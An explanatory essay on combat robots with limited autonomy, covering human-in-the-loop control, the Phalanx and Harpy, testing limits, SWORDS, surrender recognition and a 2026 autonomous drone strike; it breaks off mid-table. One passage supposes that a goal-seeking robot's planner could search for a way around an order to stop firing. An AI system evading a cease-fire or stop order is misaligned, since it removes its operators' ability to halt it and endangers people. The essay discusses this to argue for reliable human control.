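# Simple or intelligent combat robots, and the need for a reliable cease-fire

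## What is a combat robot with limited autonomy?

A combat robot is a powered machine that carries a weapon, senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts on it. Its autonomy is limited when it does part of this work alone, within bounds that people have set, and people do the rest. Machines with some of these abilities date back at least to the Second World War, when German submarines fired a torpedo that ran straight for 400 metres and then steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propeller.

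Definitions of "robot" differ on borderline cases. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, where "thinks" means more than a mechanical reflex. The Predator, an aircraft that a US Air Force crew flies by remote link, meets this definition because it makes some navigational choices by itself. A remote-controlled toy car does not, and neither does a landmine, though they allow that a future mine able to discriminate among targets would. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, requires only that an uninhabited system can sense its environment and react to it in some crude way. Whether or not a landmine counts as a robot, it is a useful, very simple example of a weapon that goes off without anyone deciding at that moment that it should.

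### Sensing, deciding, acting

Engineers divide a robot's work into a repeating cycle, which *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes. First, a radar, camera or heat sensor collects data, and software compares the data with stored patterns. A control system then selects an action based on the result. This step is usually called "deciding", which means only that the machine computes an output from an input. Finally, motors, wings, wheels or a gun carry out the action.

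The middle step varies most. The simplest control system is a list of if-then rules. A landmine has only one rule: if the weight on the mine is between X and Y kilograms, detonate. A more complex system has a mathematical model of the world, a way of scoring outcomes against a goal, and a planner that searches for the actions with the best score. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile that works out the quickest and most energy-efficient path to a target it was given in advance.

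An attack involves many such cycles: moving into position, searching, identifying what is found, selecting a target, aiming, choosing when to fire and guiding the munition to the target. A machine may do any of these alone while people do the others, so Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that calling a whole machine "autonomous" means little until one names the function. A self-driving car steers itself, but the passenger picks the destination. A drone that lands itself but waits for its crew to release a missile is autonomous in landing, but not in firing.

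Selecting targets and firing at them are the functions that matter most for law and ethics. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, and the US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomous weapons* (2021) that the surroundings trigger the weapon when they match a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The person who activated it therefore does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack.

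Writers on autonomous weapons have long disagreed about whether homing missiles count. Scharre and Horowitz exclude them if a person chose the particular ship or aircraft and the missile only homes in on it. Gubrud (2015), who favours a treaty against autonomous weapons, counts any weapon that completes an attack without further human intervention. He points out that an anti-ship missile has to score how well an unknown ship matches its stored data, and that its threshold for attack has to be below certainty or it would never hit anything. Scharre and Horowitz classify a weapon by what the human decided and Gubrud by what the machine does, but both would call a weapon autonomous if people launch it with no particular target in mind.

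### In, on and out of the loop

Three stock phrases describe how much say a person keeps over each attack.

- **In the loop:** the machine stops and waits, and a human must approve each attack.
- **On the loop:** the machine attacks without waiting, and a human who is watching can interrupt it.
- **Out of the loop:** the machine attacks, and no human can either approve or interrupt.

The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on its mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that at least 89 countries have automatic air-defence systems, whose fire controls have two modes. In one, the operator approves every launch. In the other, the system fires by itself when a threat meets its criteria, and the operator can abort. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require operator approval for every launch, though some officials think it does.

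The term "on the loop" covers widely varying degrees of human control. Scharre and Horowitz concede that when time is short, a supervisor may be unable to prevent a wrong shot and only able to stop later ones. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which shoot down incoming rockets at close range. Scharre and Horowitz class these as human-supervised, but Boulanin and Verbruggen say they must act too fast for anyone to authorise or supervise the engagement. One German model reacts in less than a millisecond. The tank's crew can switch the system off but cannot control individual shots.

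### Independence is not intelligence

A machine's independence, meaning how much it does without a human, is distinct from its intelligence, meaning how complex and flexible the processing between sensor and action is. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. A landmine is completely independent but has almost no intelligence. A remotely piloted drone may have clever software for navigation and image processing but no independence in firing, because a person must release the missile. Scharre and Horowitz compare the mine to a toaster, which also runs on a simple mechanical switch with no human in the loop but performs a different task.

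People confuse the scales of intelligence and independence because "autonomous" is used for both. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote a British definition from 2017 that is based on intelligence and requires an autonomous system to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". The American definition is based on independence and requires only that the weapon select and engage targets without further human intervention. A ship's gun that fires by fixed rules is therefore autonomous under the American definition but only automated under the British one, so two officials could agree on all the facts about the gun and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

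An army's choice concerns the second scale. A pre-programmed robot responds to its sensors only by rules that people wrote in advance and can read. An intelligent robot uses learned or general methods to classify, plan or adapt, so its designers did not write each response. There is no sharp border between the two, and many real systems mix them. Neither kind implies a particular role for the human. A commander can let a pre-programmed robot run alone for a month, or require an intelligent one to get human approval before every shot.

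### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx, the last line of defence on many warships, is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun on a swivelling mount with its own radars and computer. The US Navy first fully fitted a ship with it in 1980, and the navies of 15 other countries also use it. It needs little from the ship beyond electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working after the ship has been damaged.

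A search radar measures the position, speed and heading of whatever approaches. The computer then applies three tests:

1. Is the object getting closer?
2. Would its course, or a manoeuvre it could still make, bring it into the ship?
3. Does its speed lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust?

If an object passes all three, the mount swings to face it, and a second, narrower radar takes over the tracking at about 8 kilometres. At about 2 kilometres, the gun either opens fire automatically or recommends firing to the operator, depending on the mode the crew has set. The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets and corrects the aim until they meet. Current versions fire 75 rounds a second, so a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds.

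The Phalanx is a pre-programmed robot because people wrote these rules and can read them. None of the three tests establishes what the object is, so an aircraft that flew like a missile would pass them. Larger air-defence systems often carry equipment that sends a radio challenge which friendly aircraft answer, but the Phalanx has none.

The ship's commander decides when to activate the gun, and an operator supervises it and can abort. In automatic mode, the human is therefore on the loop. A missile at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, crosses the last 2 kilometres in under seven seconds, which leaves little time to approve each shot. In an AFP interview published by Boursorama as *Robots tueurs* (2026), Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, said that crews oversee such systems without approving each strike. He judges the risk to civilians limited as long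 as the systems are used on the high seas against missiles with a recognisable signature.

### The Harpy

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It seeks enemy radars. Israel Aerospace Industries first tested it in 1989 and has sold it to several countries, including India, South Korea and China. It is 2.7 metres long, has a small propeller engine and carries a 32-kilogram warhead. Before launch, its operators set the search area, the flight time and the category of target. The Harpy then flies a search pattern, and when its receiver picks up a radar signal that meets its criteria, it dives into the transmitter and explodes.

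None of this requires much intelligence. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars. The HARM flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour for about 90 kilometres, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes, and firing one is pointless unless the pilot already knows of a radar to fire it at. The Harpy flies at 185 kilometres an hour. With the 500-kilometre range that Scharre and Horowitz give, it can search for more than two and a half hours. Other sources give a range of 200 kilometres, which still allows over an hour. A loitering munition's seeker can be as simple as a homing missile's. The machine, rather than the pilot, chooses the target because it has more time and a larger area to search.

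Scharre and Horowitz classify the Harpy as out of the loop, which by their definition means that controllers cannot monitor its performance and step in to halt it. Humans control it only before launch. Gisel worries that the radar such weapons find may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use.

### The legal duties and the two orders

Three ideas from the law of armed conflict recur in discussions of these machines. Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians. Proportionality bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Human Rights Watch (2012) counts both among the most important rules for protecting civilians in war. A person becomes *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", through surrender, wounds or capture, and the law then protects them from attack.

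The duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. A mine cannot tell a soldier's weight from a farmer's, which Gisel gives as the reason for the ban on anti-personnel mines. The Phalanx has no rule about civilians either, so its crew has to meet the duty of distinction by choosing where and when to switch it on. Choosing in advance works tolerably well against missiles over open water, but badly where the facts can change afterwards. Gisel's example is a fighter who surrenders or is wounded after someone activates a weapon but before it fires.

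Armies already use two orders to deal with changed facts. "Fire" is the order for a soldier or a weapon to begin shooting, and "cease fire", in its plain sense, is the order to stop. A robot that obeys the first must always obey the second, because an attack that was lawful when the order to fire was given may be unlawful ten seconds later, and only an order to stop can convey that change to the weapon.

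The Phalanx can meet this requirement, at least in principle. Its operators are aboard the same ship and can shut it down by hand if the software fails, although they cannot stop bullets already in the air. Firing the Harpy means launching it, and the version that Scharre and Horowitz describe cannot receive orders during flight.

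## Why would an army choose a robot that follows a fixed programme?

The Phalanx's three tests are short, and an officer who has read them knows before the ship sails which targets the gun may fire at and which it will ignore. An army that chooses such a machine gives up flexibility. In return, a commander can predict what it will do, engineers can test it, lawyers can review it, and investigators can trace blame when it kills the wrong person. It is also cheap and has no aims of its own.

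### Prediction and obedience

MCDC's *Policy Guidance*, which a multinational defence group drew up in 2013 and 2014, says that automatic functioning needs fixed inputs, fixed rules and defined outputs. Fixed rules let a platoon leader tell a patrol which strip of ground to stay off, and for how long.

It is harder to assure an army of how a robot that learns will behave. Lin and colleagues argue that designers cannot know with reasonable certainty what such a robot will learn, because if they did, they would programme it in instead. This slightly overstates the case, since designers may know roughly what a robot will learn without knowing the details, but the details matter a great deal when the robot has a gun.

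An army may also choose a fixed programme because it wants a robot that obeys. The British officer Guy Edwards, in *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, a 2013 paper for the Royal Air Force's journal, starts from a ten-level scale of automation that researchers first proposed in 1978. At the top level, the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Edwards cannot imagine any armed force wanting such a machine, because commanders would not field a system they had no control over. Armin Krishnan, a scholar of security studies, similarly argues in E-International Relations that armies are unlikely to want weapons clever enough to question or reject an order.

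This is hard to disagree with, but it is a weaker argument for simple robots than it may seem. Edwards does not favour simple robots, and spends most of the paper arguing for highly automated ones that stay under human oversight. Simple weapons can also be beyond anyone's control. A landmine, for example, has no way to receive orders after a soldier buries it.

The advantage of a fixed programme is that it has no goal. A rule of the form "if these conditions hold, fire" contains no objective that an order to stop would frustrate, and no planner that could search for a way around the order. If such a robot keeps firing after someone tells it to stop, the cause is a fault that engineers can look for, such as a jammed radio, a broken switch or a missing line of code.

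### How much testing is enough?

Suppose a robot fires or holds fire depending on five yes-or-no conditions. Each condition doubles the number of possible situations, so there are 32. An engineer can list all 32 on one sheet of paper with the correct response to each, then test the programme's logic in every one.

A fixed programme with 20 yes-or-no conditions has 1,048,576 possible cases. A person checking one a minute without stopping would need about two years, but a computer checking 1,000 a second would finish in under 18 minutes. Specifying the correct response for each case is harder. People usually do this by writing a separate, shorter statement of what the robot must never do.

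Engineers cannot list every case when the input is a picture. There are 2^10,000 possible images of 100 by 100 dots where each dot is either black or white. That number has more than 3,000 digits, and a real camera produces far larger pictures in colour. Engineers therefore have to run trials on a sample of images and infer the results for the rest.

The inference works as follows. Let *p* be the chance that the robot fails in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that *p* is small. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have given a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

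(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

300 clean trials show only that the robot fails less than once in 100. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000, an army needs about 300,000 clean trials. At one trial every ten minutes, day and night, that takes more than five and a half years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials. If the engineers repair the fault, they have a new programme and, strictly, have to start counting again. A robot that goes on learning in the field also changes its own programme, so its old trials become weaker and weaker evidence of how often it will fail.

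Even one failure in 100,000 decisions may be too many, because a fleet of 100 robots that each make 1,000 decisions a day would average one failure a day.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Each trial is a draw from some mixture of weather, terrain, light and human behaviour, and 3/*n* limits the failure rate across that mixture. If all 300,000 trials took place in summer, the robot might still fail every time in snow. If 1% of them had been in snow, those 3,000 trials without a failure would give a bound for snow of one failure in 1,000, a hundred times weaker than the overall bound. This problem is worse in war than in ordinary engineering because the enemy is trying to change the conditions. An opponent who finds a kind of camouflage that fools the robot will use it constantly, and the average failure rate from the trials will then no longer predict how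 often the robot fails.

A check of all 32 cases does not depend on the weather, but it covers only the logic. Someone still has to test whether the sensors give the correct "yes" or "no". This is easier for some conditions than others. Engineers can compare a radar's speed reading with the true speed of a test aircraft, but no instrument gives the true value of "this person is a combatant".

Large programmes bring back the problem that listing was supposed to solve. In a chapter of *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, John Canning of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center and Dabringer (2010) consider a proposed software module that would apply the rules of engagement, an army's instructions on when its forces may fire. They put the probability of delivering the module free of bugs at close to zero, even after extensive testing, and point out that nobody could know when the last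 bug was gone.

### Lawyers, investigators and accountants

Military lawyers have to review a new American weapon before full production. According to Dabringer and Canning, they typically consider whether there is a military need for the weapon, whether it can distinguish lawful targets from protected people and objects, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a treaty or domestic law forbids it. If the robot follows a fixed programme, a lawyer can read its rules, check them against each of these questions and object to a particular line. A learned classifier has no such readable rules, so the lawyer has to rely on a record of trials and judge whether their conditions resembled those of the war.

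Readable rules also help after an accident. In *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, Peter Singer (2009) describes an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan in 2002 who mistook flashing lights from a Canadian night exercise for enemy fire and dropped a 500-pound bomb without permission. The bomb killed four Canadians and wounded eight, and the pilot was found guilty of dereliction of duty. A US Navy officer asked Singer who would have been accountable if an autonomous aircraft had dropped the bomb: the programmers, the squadron's commander, or the senior commander who authorised its use?

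If a robot follows a fixed programme and logs its sensor readings, investigators can find out whether a mistake came from a bad rule, a faulty sensor reading, or an officer who switched the robot on in the wrong place. Edwards expects "black-box" recorders to make this easier than reconstructing what a soldier did. Responsibility may still be spread across a team of forty programmers, but a responsibility gap is a greater worry with machines whose behaviour nobody wrote.

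The argument from cost is weaker, though it has some historical support. In 1979 the US Army began work on the Aquila, a small propeller drone meant to circle over the front and send back information. According to Singer, the Army then added night vision, a laser designator, protection against ground fire and secure communications, and each addition made the aircraft heavier or worsened something else. The Army had planned to get 780 drones for $560 million. By 1987 it had spent over $1 billion on a few prototypes, and the programme was cancelled.

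Cost comparisons with soldiers are more doubtful. Ben Crispin, writing in Strange Horizons in 2008, prices an armed ground robot at $230,000 and cites a Pentagon estimate of about $4 million for a soldier over a lifetime. Shay (2010), in *Pandora's Box*, a paper for the US Naval War College, objects that each ground robot of the time needed its own operator, so a force with robots needed at least as many soldiers as one without, plus people to repair the robots. This objection applies to remote-controlled robots. A pre-programmed robot that runs alone needs no operator, which is much of its appeal to people who manage budgets.

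### Singer's checklist

What would the rules for a ground robot look like? Singer gives an example, a list of checks that a robot might run before firing at a tank:

1. Is the target a Soviet-made T-80 tank?
2. Is it inside an authorised free-fire zone?
3. Are there friendly units within 200 metres?
4. Are there civilians within 200 metres?

If the answers are yes, yes, no and no, the robot fires without human approval. Four yes-or-no conditions make 16 cases, and the robot holds fire in the other 15, so an engineer could check the logic quickly.

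Getting the answers is the difficult part. Checking the zone is easy, since the robot only has to compare two positions on a map. Identifying the type of tank is harder, but a T-80 has a known shape and size. Friendly units can carry beacons, although a beacon may break and an ally may not have one.

Civilians carry no beacons. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers more than 12 hectares, and in a town that area may contain hundreds of rooms that the robot's sensors cannot see into. In Singer's version, the robot's answer to the fourth question is "No civilians detected", which does not mean that none are there. Somebody has to decide how thorough the search must be before that answer is treated as meaning there are none, and whether the man who has just carried a box to the tank is a civilian. The condition looks like a simple yes or no because a person has built these judgements into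 it.

Singer thinks the difficulty begins even earlier, with deciding who counts as an enemy and so belongs on the list. An enemy may be hiding behind a child, or plotting an attack that has not begun. Lawyers and politicians argue at length about such cases, and Singer sees no reason why they would be easier for robots.

The list also has no line about surrender. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers saw a Pioneer, a small unarmed drone that spotted targets for battleship guns, and waved white bedsheets and undershirts at it. Singer calls this the first time that soldiers surrendered to an unmanned system. People were watching the Pioneer's pictures, whereas a robot running the four checks would have found the tank, the zone and the distances unchanged, and fired. A programmer could add a fifth line for white flags, but would then have to describe every way that people signal surrender.

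### Let machines target machines

Canning's proposal avoids most of these judgements by changing the target. It grew out of a meeting in Dahlgren, Virginia, on 23 September 2003. Canning (2009) recounts in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* that Navy engineers there wanted to know what it would take to build armed machines that could decide for themselves when to fire. They invited lawyers from the Navy and the office of the Secretary of Defense.

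The Navy's lawyers were going to require a human in the loop for any unmanned weapon designed to target people. But if the machine targeted the "bow" or the "arrow" rather than the "archer", they thought it might be allowed to fire on its own. Canning made this into a rule, stated in 2006 slides hosted by NDIA, an American defence-industry association: let the machines target other machines, and let men target men. A robot could destroy enemy weapons freely but, as The Register (2007) reported, would need a human operator's permission before attacking people.

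Canning then found that armies had been doing this for years. Dabringer and Canning list the CAPTOR, a sea mine that attacks submarines but not surface ships, and the automatic modes of the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems. They make the same distinction between landmines, where anti-tank mines, which target things, remain legal but anti-personnel mines are banned.

Under the proposal, robots would not only choose different targets but also use non-lethal devices to persuade soldiers to drop their weapons, and then destroy the weapons. Canning's "dream machine" would walk up to an enemy soldier, take the rifle, saw it in half with a diamond-tipped blade, hand back the pieces and wish the soldier a nice day. If the enemy is inside the weapon, the robot could wreck a ship's steering or put a hole through a tank's gun barrel.

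That machine would have to be complex. A fixed programme suits the more modest part of the proposal, because engineers can write a rule that identifies a missile or a submarine by its physical features, but they can't do this for a combatant. Even so, Canning shows a cruise ship beside a warship in his slides and asks how a machine is to tell them apart.

The idea works best against targets with no people inside, such as incoming missiles. A shell that destroys a tank will probably kill its crew. Canning accepts this because the crew are lawful targets. But they are lawful targets only until they surrender, so a machine that attacks crewed weapons must still take account of whether the crew have surrendered, which its rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

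### The robot that never fired

SWORDS, the first armed ground robot that the US Army sent to a war, made no firing decisions. Foster-Miller, a Massachusetts company, built it by replacing the gripping arm on its tracked bomb-disposal robot, the Talon, with a gun mount. A soldier watched through its five cameras and steered, aimed and fired it by radio or fibre-optic cable. This lack of autonomy should have made it the easiest kind of armed robot to trust.

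According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, the Army was preparing in January 2005 to send 18 of the robots to Iraq in March or April. Only three arrived, in June 2007. Radio problems seem to have caused part of the delay. Crispin reports in Strange Horizons that earlier versions had sometimes ignored commands or acted on them as much as eight seconds late. The engineers changed the robot so that it discarded any command that did not arrive at once, and added a switch to shut it down. Discarding late commands is a good rule for an order to fire, since the target may be gone eight seconds later, but it would be a terrible rule for an order to stop.

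The robots never fired a shot in combat. The Army, in a statement quoted by Shay, said only that the 3rd Infantry Division used them for surveillance and guard duty. Stew Magnuson writes in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the commander in the field had them weighed down with sandbags, and that they never moved from their positions. Singer lists street patrols and sniping among their uses, but this is hard to reconcile with the Army's statement or with Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, in which a Foster-Miller executive said that they were stuck behind sandbags and not patrolling.

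The Army never fully explained why. According to early press reports, the robots aimed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command, but Lin and colleagues note that later reports denied this. Magnuson describes a demonstration for senior officers, shortly before deployment, at which one robot's chassis moved on its own. Foster-Miller denied any such incident in that period but admitted three movement faults in earlier testing, caused by a loose wire, a break in the solder and a motor that shut down to avoid overheating.

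Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who worked on the Army's requirements for ground robots, had opposed sending SWORDS into combat. In AFCEA's *Armed Ground Robots Prepare for Action*, England cites doubts about mechanical reliability and poor training, and says that nobody had "the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot". England also feared that one accident, especially one that killed a civilian, could set the research back a decade. The Army had wanted 80 more armed robots but never built them.

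None of the faults that Foster-Miller admitted involved judgement. A robot that has perfect rules, or leaves every decision to a soldier, can still swing its gun the wrong way because of a bad joint. A robot with a simple programme also needs reliable wiring and a reliable radio, and engineers can only establish that reliability with trials.

### When simple rules go wrong

Even when each rule in a programme is easy to understand, their combined effect can be hard to predict. Lin and colleagues note that teams now write programmes with millions of lines, that no single member knows the whole programme, and that its parts may interact in ways nobody has tested. They give examples from electricity grids, including a fallen tree in 2003 that set off a chain of computer-initiated blackouts across the eastern United States and Canada. The blackouts affected tens of millions of people and left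 almost no time for anyone to intervene.

Two robots from the same army could also end up firing at each other. Suppose each has the rule "return fire at any gun that fires towards you", and an engineer has checked every case for one robot alone and found no fault. Then a stray shot from one robot passes close to the other, which fires back, and both continue until they run out of ammunition. The engineer missed this fault because it arises only when the two robots interact.

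Memory also makes a programme harder to test. If a robot with 20 conditions responds to its last three readings instead of only the latest, the number of cases rises from about a million to 2^60, or more than a billion billion. A computer that checked a million cases a second would need over 36,000 years. Mathematical proof can sometimes cover such a programme by treating whole groups of cases at once, but being able to read the rules no longer guarantees that anyone can check every case. Fixed programmes are easier to test only when they are small and simple, so an army can lose this advantage long before it adds any learning. Simple automatic weapons have also had fatal accidents.

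The other weakness is that enemies can also predict what the robot will do. Krishnan warns in E-International Relations that an opponent who works out the exact limits of a rule-based machine may defeat it easily. Singer's checklist, for example, stops the robot from firing when civilians are within 200 metres. This rule is meant to protect civilians, but an enemy who noticed it would have a reason to park every tank next to an apartment block.

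An army has some answers to this. The enemy has to infer the rules from what the robot does, and the army can change the settings, as a Phalanx crew can change the gun's speed limits. Rechecking after each change is quick when there are only 32 cases. But changing the settings helps only if some setting would work, and there may be none against tanks parked beside apartment blocks. Krishnan concludes that weapons with fixed rules are mainly useful for defending an area, and would have little success in attack against an enemy sophisticated enough to exploit what the weapons cannot recognise.

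## What can a more intelligent robot do that a simple one cannot?

A robot with a fixed programme can respond only to conditions that its designers foresaw and its sensors can measure. In 2011 the US Department of Defense published a roadmap for moving beyond such programmes. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (Sharkey and Suchman, 2013) quotes the roadmap's distinction between "automatic" systems, which run a full set of instructions, and "autonomous" ones, which can pursue a goal in unpredictable situations. Sharkey, a roboticist, and Suchman, an anthropologist, want a ban on robots that choose whom to kill, but they also give one of the clearest examples of what a simple weapon misses.

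### A radar on a hospital roof

The Harpy compares each radar signal it receives with a database and attacks if the signal is not friendly. Sharkey and Suchman object that this ignores where the radar is. The same model of radar might stand beside an anti-aircraft battery or on the roof of a hospital. The signal would be identical, so no change to the rule could distinguish the two cases. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), calls the weapon "fully autonomous", and by the American definition it is. But CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that the Harpy cannot learn or change its rules.

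A better fixed programme would solve part of the problem. Engineers could load a map of hospitals and forbid attacks within 200 metres of one. This would protect hospitals marked before launch, but not a school that doctors had turned into a field hospital a week earlier. The signs of a hospital there might be ambulances in the yard and a red cross painted on a bedsheet. Nobody can write a set of measurements that fits every field hospital and nothing else. A classifier that has learned from thousands of pictures might recognise a field hospital that its designers never saw, and a robot that can plan could circle for a better view before attacking.

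When a classifier that can only cancel attacks mistakes a hospital for a warehouse, the weapon does no more harm than a Harpy would have done in the same place. But commanders might come to trust the classifier and send the weapon over towns where they would never have sent a Harpy.

### Recognising surrender

Singer's checklist did not include surrender, and adding it would be difficult. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, grants that a machine may be able to pick out enemy soldiers, perhaps by looking for a human-sized heat source next to the radar echo of a gun. A man who has just laid his rifle at his feet still fits that description, so the robot has to recognise that he is surrendering in order to spare him.

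Signals of surrender also differ between countries and between kinds of unit, so Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, concludes that the robot must recognise the intention to surrender. It must also cope with false surrenders, which the law calls perfidy. A rule such as "hold fire if the hands are up" treats a real surrender and a trick the same, but a soldier can consider that the same unit used this trick yesterday, or that somebody is still crouching behind the machine gun.

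Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a machine could not learn to do this, but in 2015 he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Part of that forecast already looks too pessimistic, since AI models can now describe a photograph of a man with his hands raised. Doing the same from a fast aircraft, through smoke, on a small onboard computer is harder, and judging whether the man means it is harder still. In WGCU's November 2026 report *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, the Red Cross legal adviser Georgia Haines warns that the technology cannot yet understand such signals in context as a human does.

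Sparrow offers three possible standards for how often a robot may overlook a surrender: the actual record of soldiers in the field, the record of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Suppose that ordinary soldiers overlook 10 surrenders in 100 and careful ones overlook 4. A robot that overlooks 6 would save lives if it replaced ordinary soldiers, but it would fall short of what an army already demands of them. Sparrow thinks that people who judge by consequences should accept such a robot, while people who think that a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked should ask for more. He leaves the choice open. To use the lowest standard, an army would need to know how often its own soldiers shoot at people who are surrendering, which seems hard to find out.

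### When the radio link fails

A remote-controlled drone sends pictures to its operator by radio and receives commands. An enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, so that the drone and operator cannot pick out each other's signals. Even if the drone is undamaged, nobody can aim it. A robot that has to ask permission before each shot has the same weakness. Sparrow counts the ability to fight without a link, along with speed, among the main advantages of autonomous weapons, and points out that requiring them to ask permission would sacrifice both. Some robots use a cable instead, as SWORDS could, but its length limits their range.

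Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to hand some or all of the operator's decisions to software. If the operator flies the drone all the way, the link has to last until impact. If the operator picks a target and software steers the final stretch, the link has to last only until the software has locked on. If the operator picks an area and the software finds a target there, the drone needs no link after launch. Software that follows a chosen object can be fairly simple, but software that searches a street for a target has to classify the objects it detects.

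Ukraine's Bumblebee, made by a venture backed by former Google head Eric Schmidt, belongs to the middle type. According to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, which summarises New York Times reporting, once an operator points it at a target, it can complete the attack even if jamming cuts the operator off. Perennial Autonomy, an American company that Schmidt founded and financed, developed the Hornet, which can carry 4.5 kilograms and hit a target at 200 kilometres an hour. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that it can apparently pilot itself once it is over Russian-held territory.

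Most of the evidence on the Russian side comes from wreckage. Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer suited to image recognition, in a downed long-range attack drone. United24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* reports that the computer probably allows the drone to recognise targets and steer itself at the end of its flight. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes a smaller model, the V2U, which carries a similar computer and, according to Ukrainian intelligence, selects its own targets. The V2U navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground, probably because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable.

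The fact that a computer could choose targets does not prove that anyone used it that way, and Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in publicising Russian weapons. Until 2026, both armies seem to have used machine vision on a large scale only for the final approach to a target that a human had picked.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that software had chosen the final target, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

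The drone had been flying in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted a radio signal. Similar drones that hit the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the module, but told the newspaper that it does not sell such parts in Russia. The memory was not encrypted, so the experts could see stored images of the terrain and code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

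The missing antennas prove little by themselves, because a drone without one could be flying a route that people had programmed, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is better evidence, but Ukrainian officials are the source for it, and the wreckage they showed reporters came from other drones. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

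Humans reportedly set the destination, a particular petrol station. The software reportedly chose the exact target on arrival, probably the propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a neighbouring building and blew up against the wall.

The deaths therefore reflect a failure in flying and do not show that the software mistook people for propane tanks. A better classifier would not have made the people at the station any safer, since humans had sent the drone there and trained it to look for propane tanks. Its intelligence allowed the attack to go ahead without a radio link but did not help it distinguish civilian from military targets. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called the drone a pre-programmed tool. But if a learned classifier picked the target, the drone was an intelligent robot, though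 not a very intelligent one.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Landmines also kill without a human in the loop, so this is not literally true, but a weapon that flew to a city and used a trained classifier to choose what to hit there was new. Ukraine is testing similar systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, and as of August nobody had reported any deaths from them.

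### Could robots obey the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Ethical Robots in Warfare* that intelligent robots could eventually be more humane in battle than people are. He developed this claim in research for the US Army.

Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure at a window must either risk being shot or risk killing a civilian, whereas a robot can wait, move closer, or let itself be destroyed. Arkin adds that robots need not feel fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new facts to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots serving alongside soldiers could also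 report any crimes they recorded, and their presence might discourage some crimes.

Self-protection is a good reason to prefer robots to soldiers, but it does not show that the robots should be autonomous. The operator of a remote-controlled robot is not in danger either, and can also risk waiting. Speed is a better argument for autonomy, because a robot that must consult its operator reacts more slowly.

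For evidence that soldiers behave badly, Arkin relies on an Army survey. Between 28 August and 3 October 2006, a mental health team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, list the soldiers' answers:

| What soldiers reported in 2006 | Share |
|---|---|
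| Had insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 37% |
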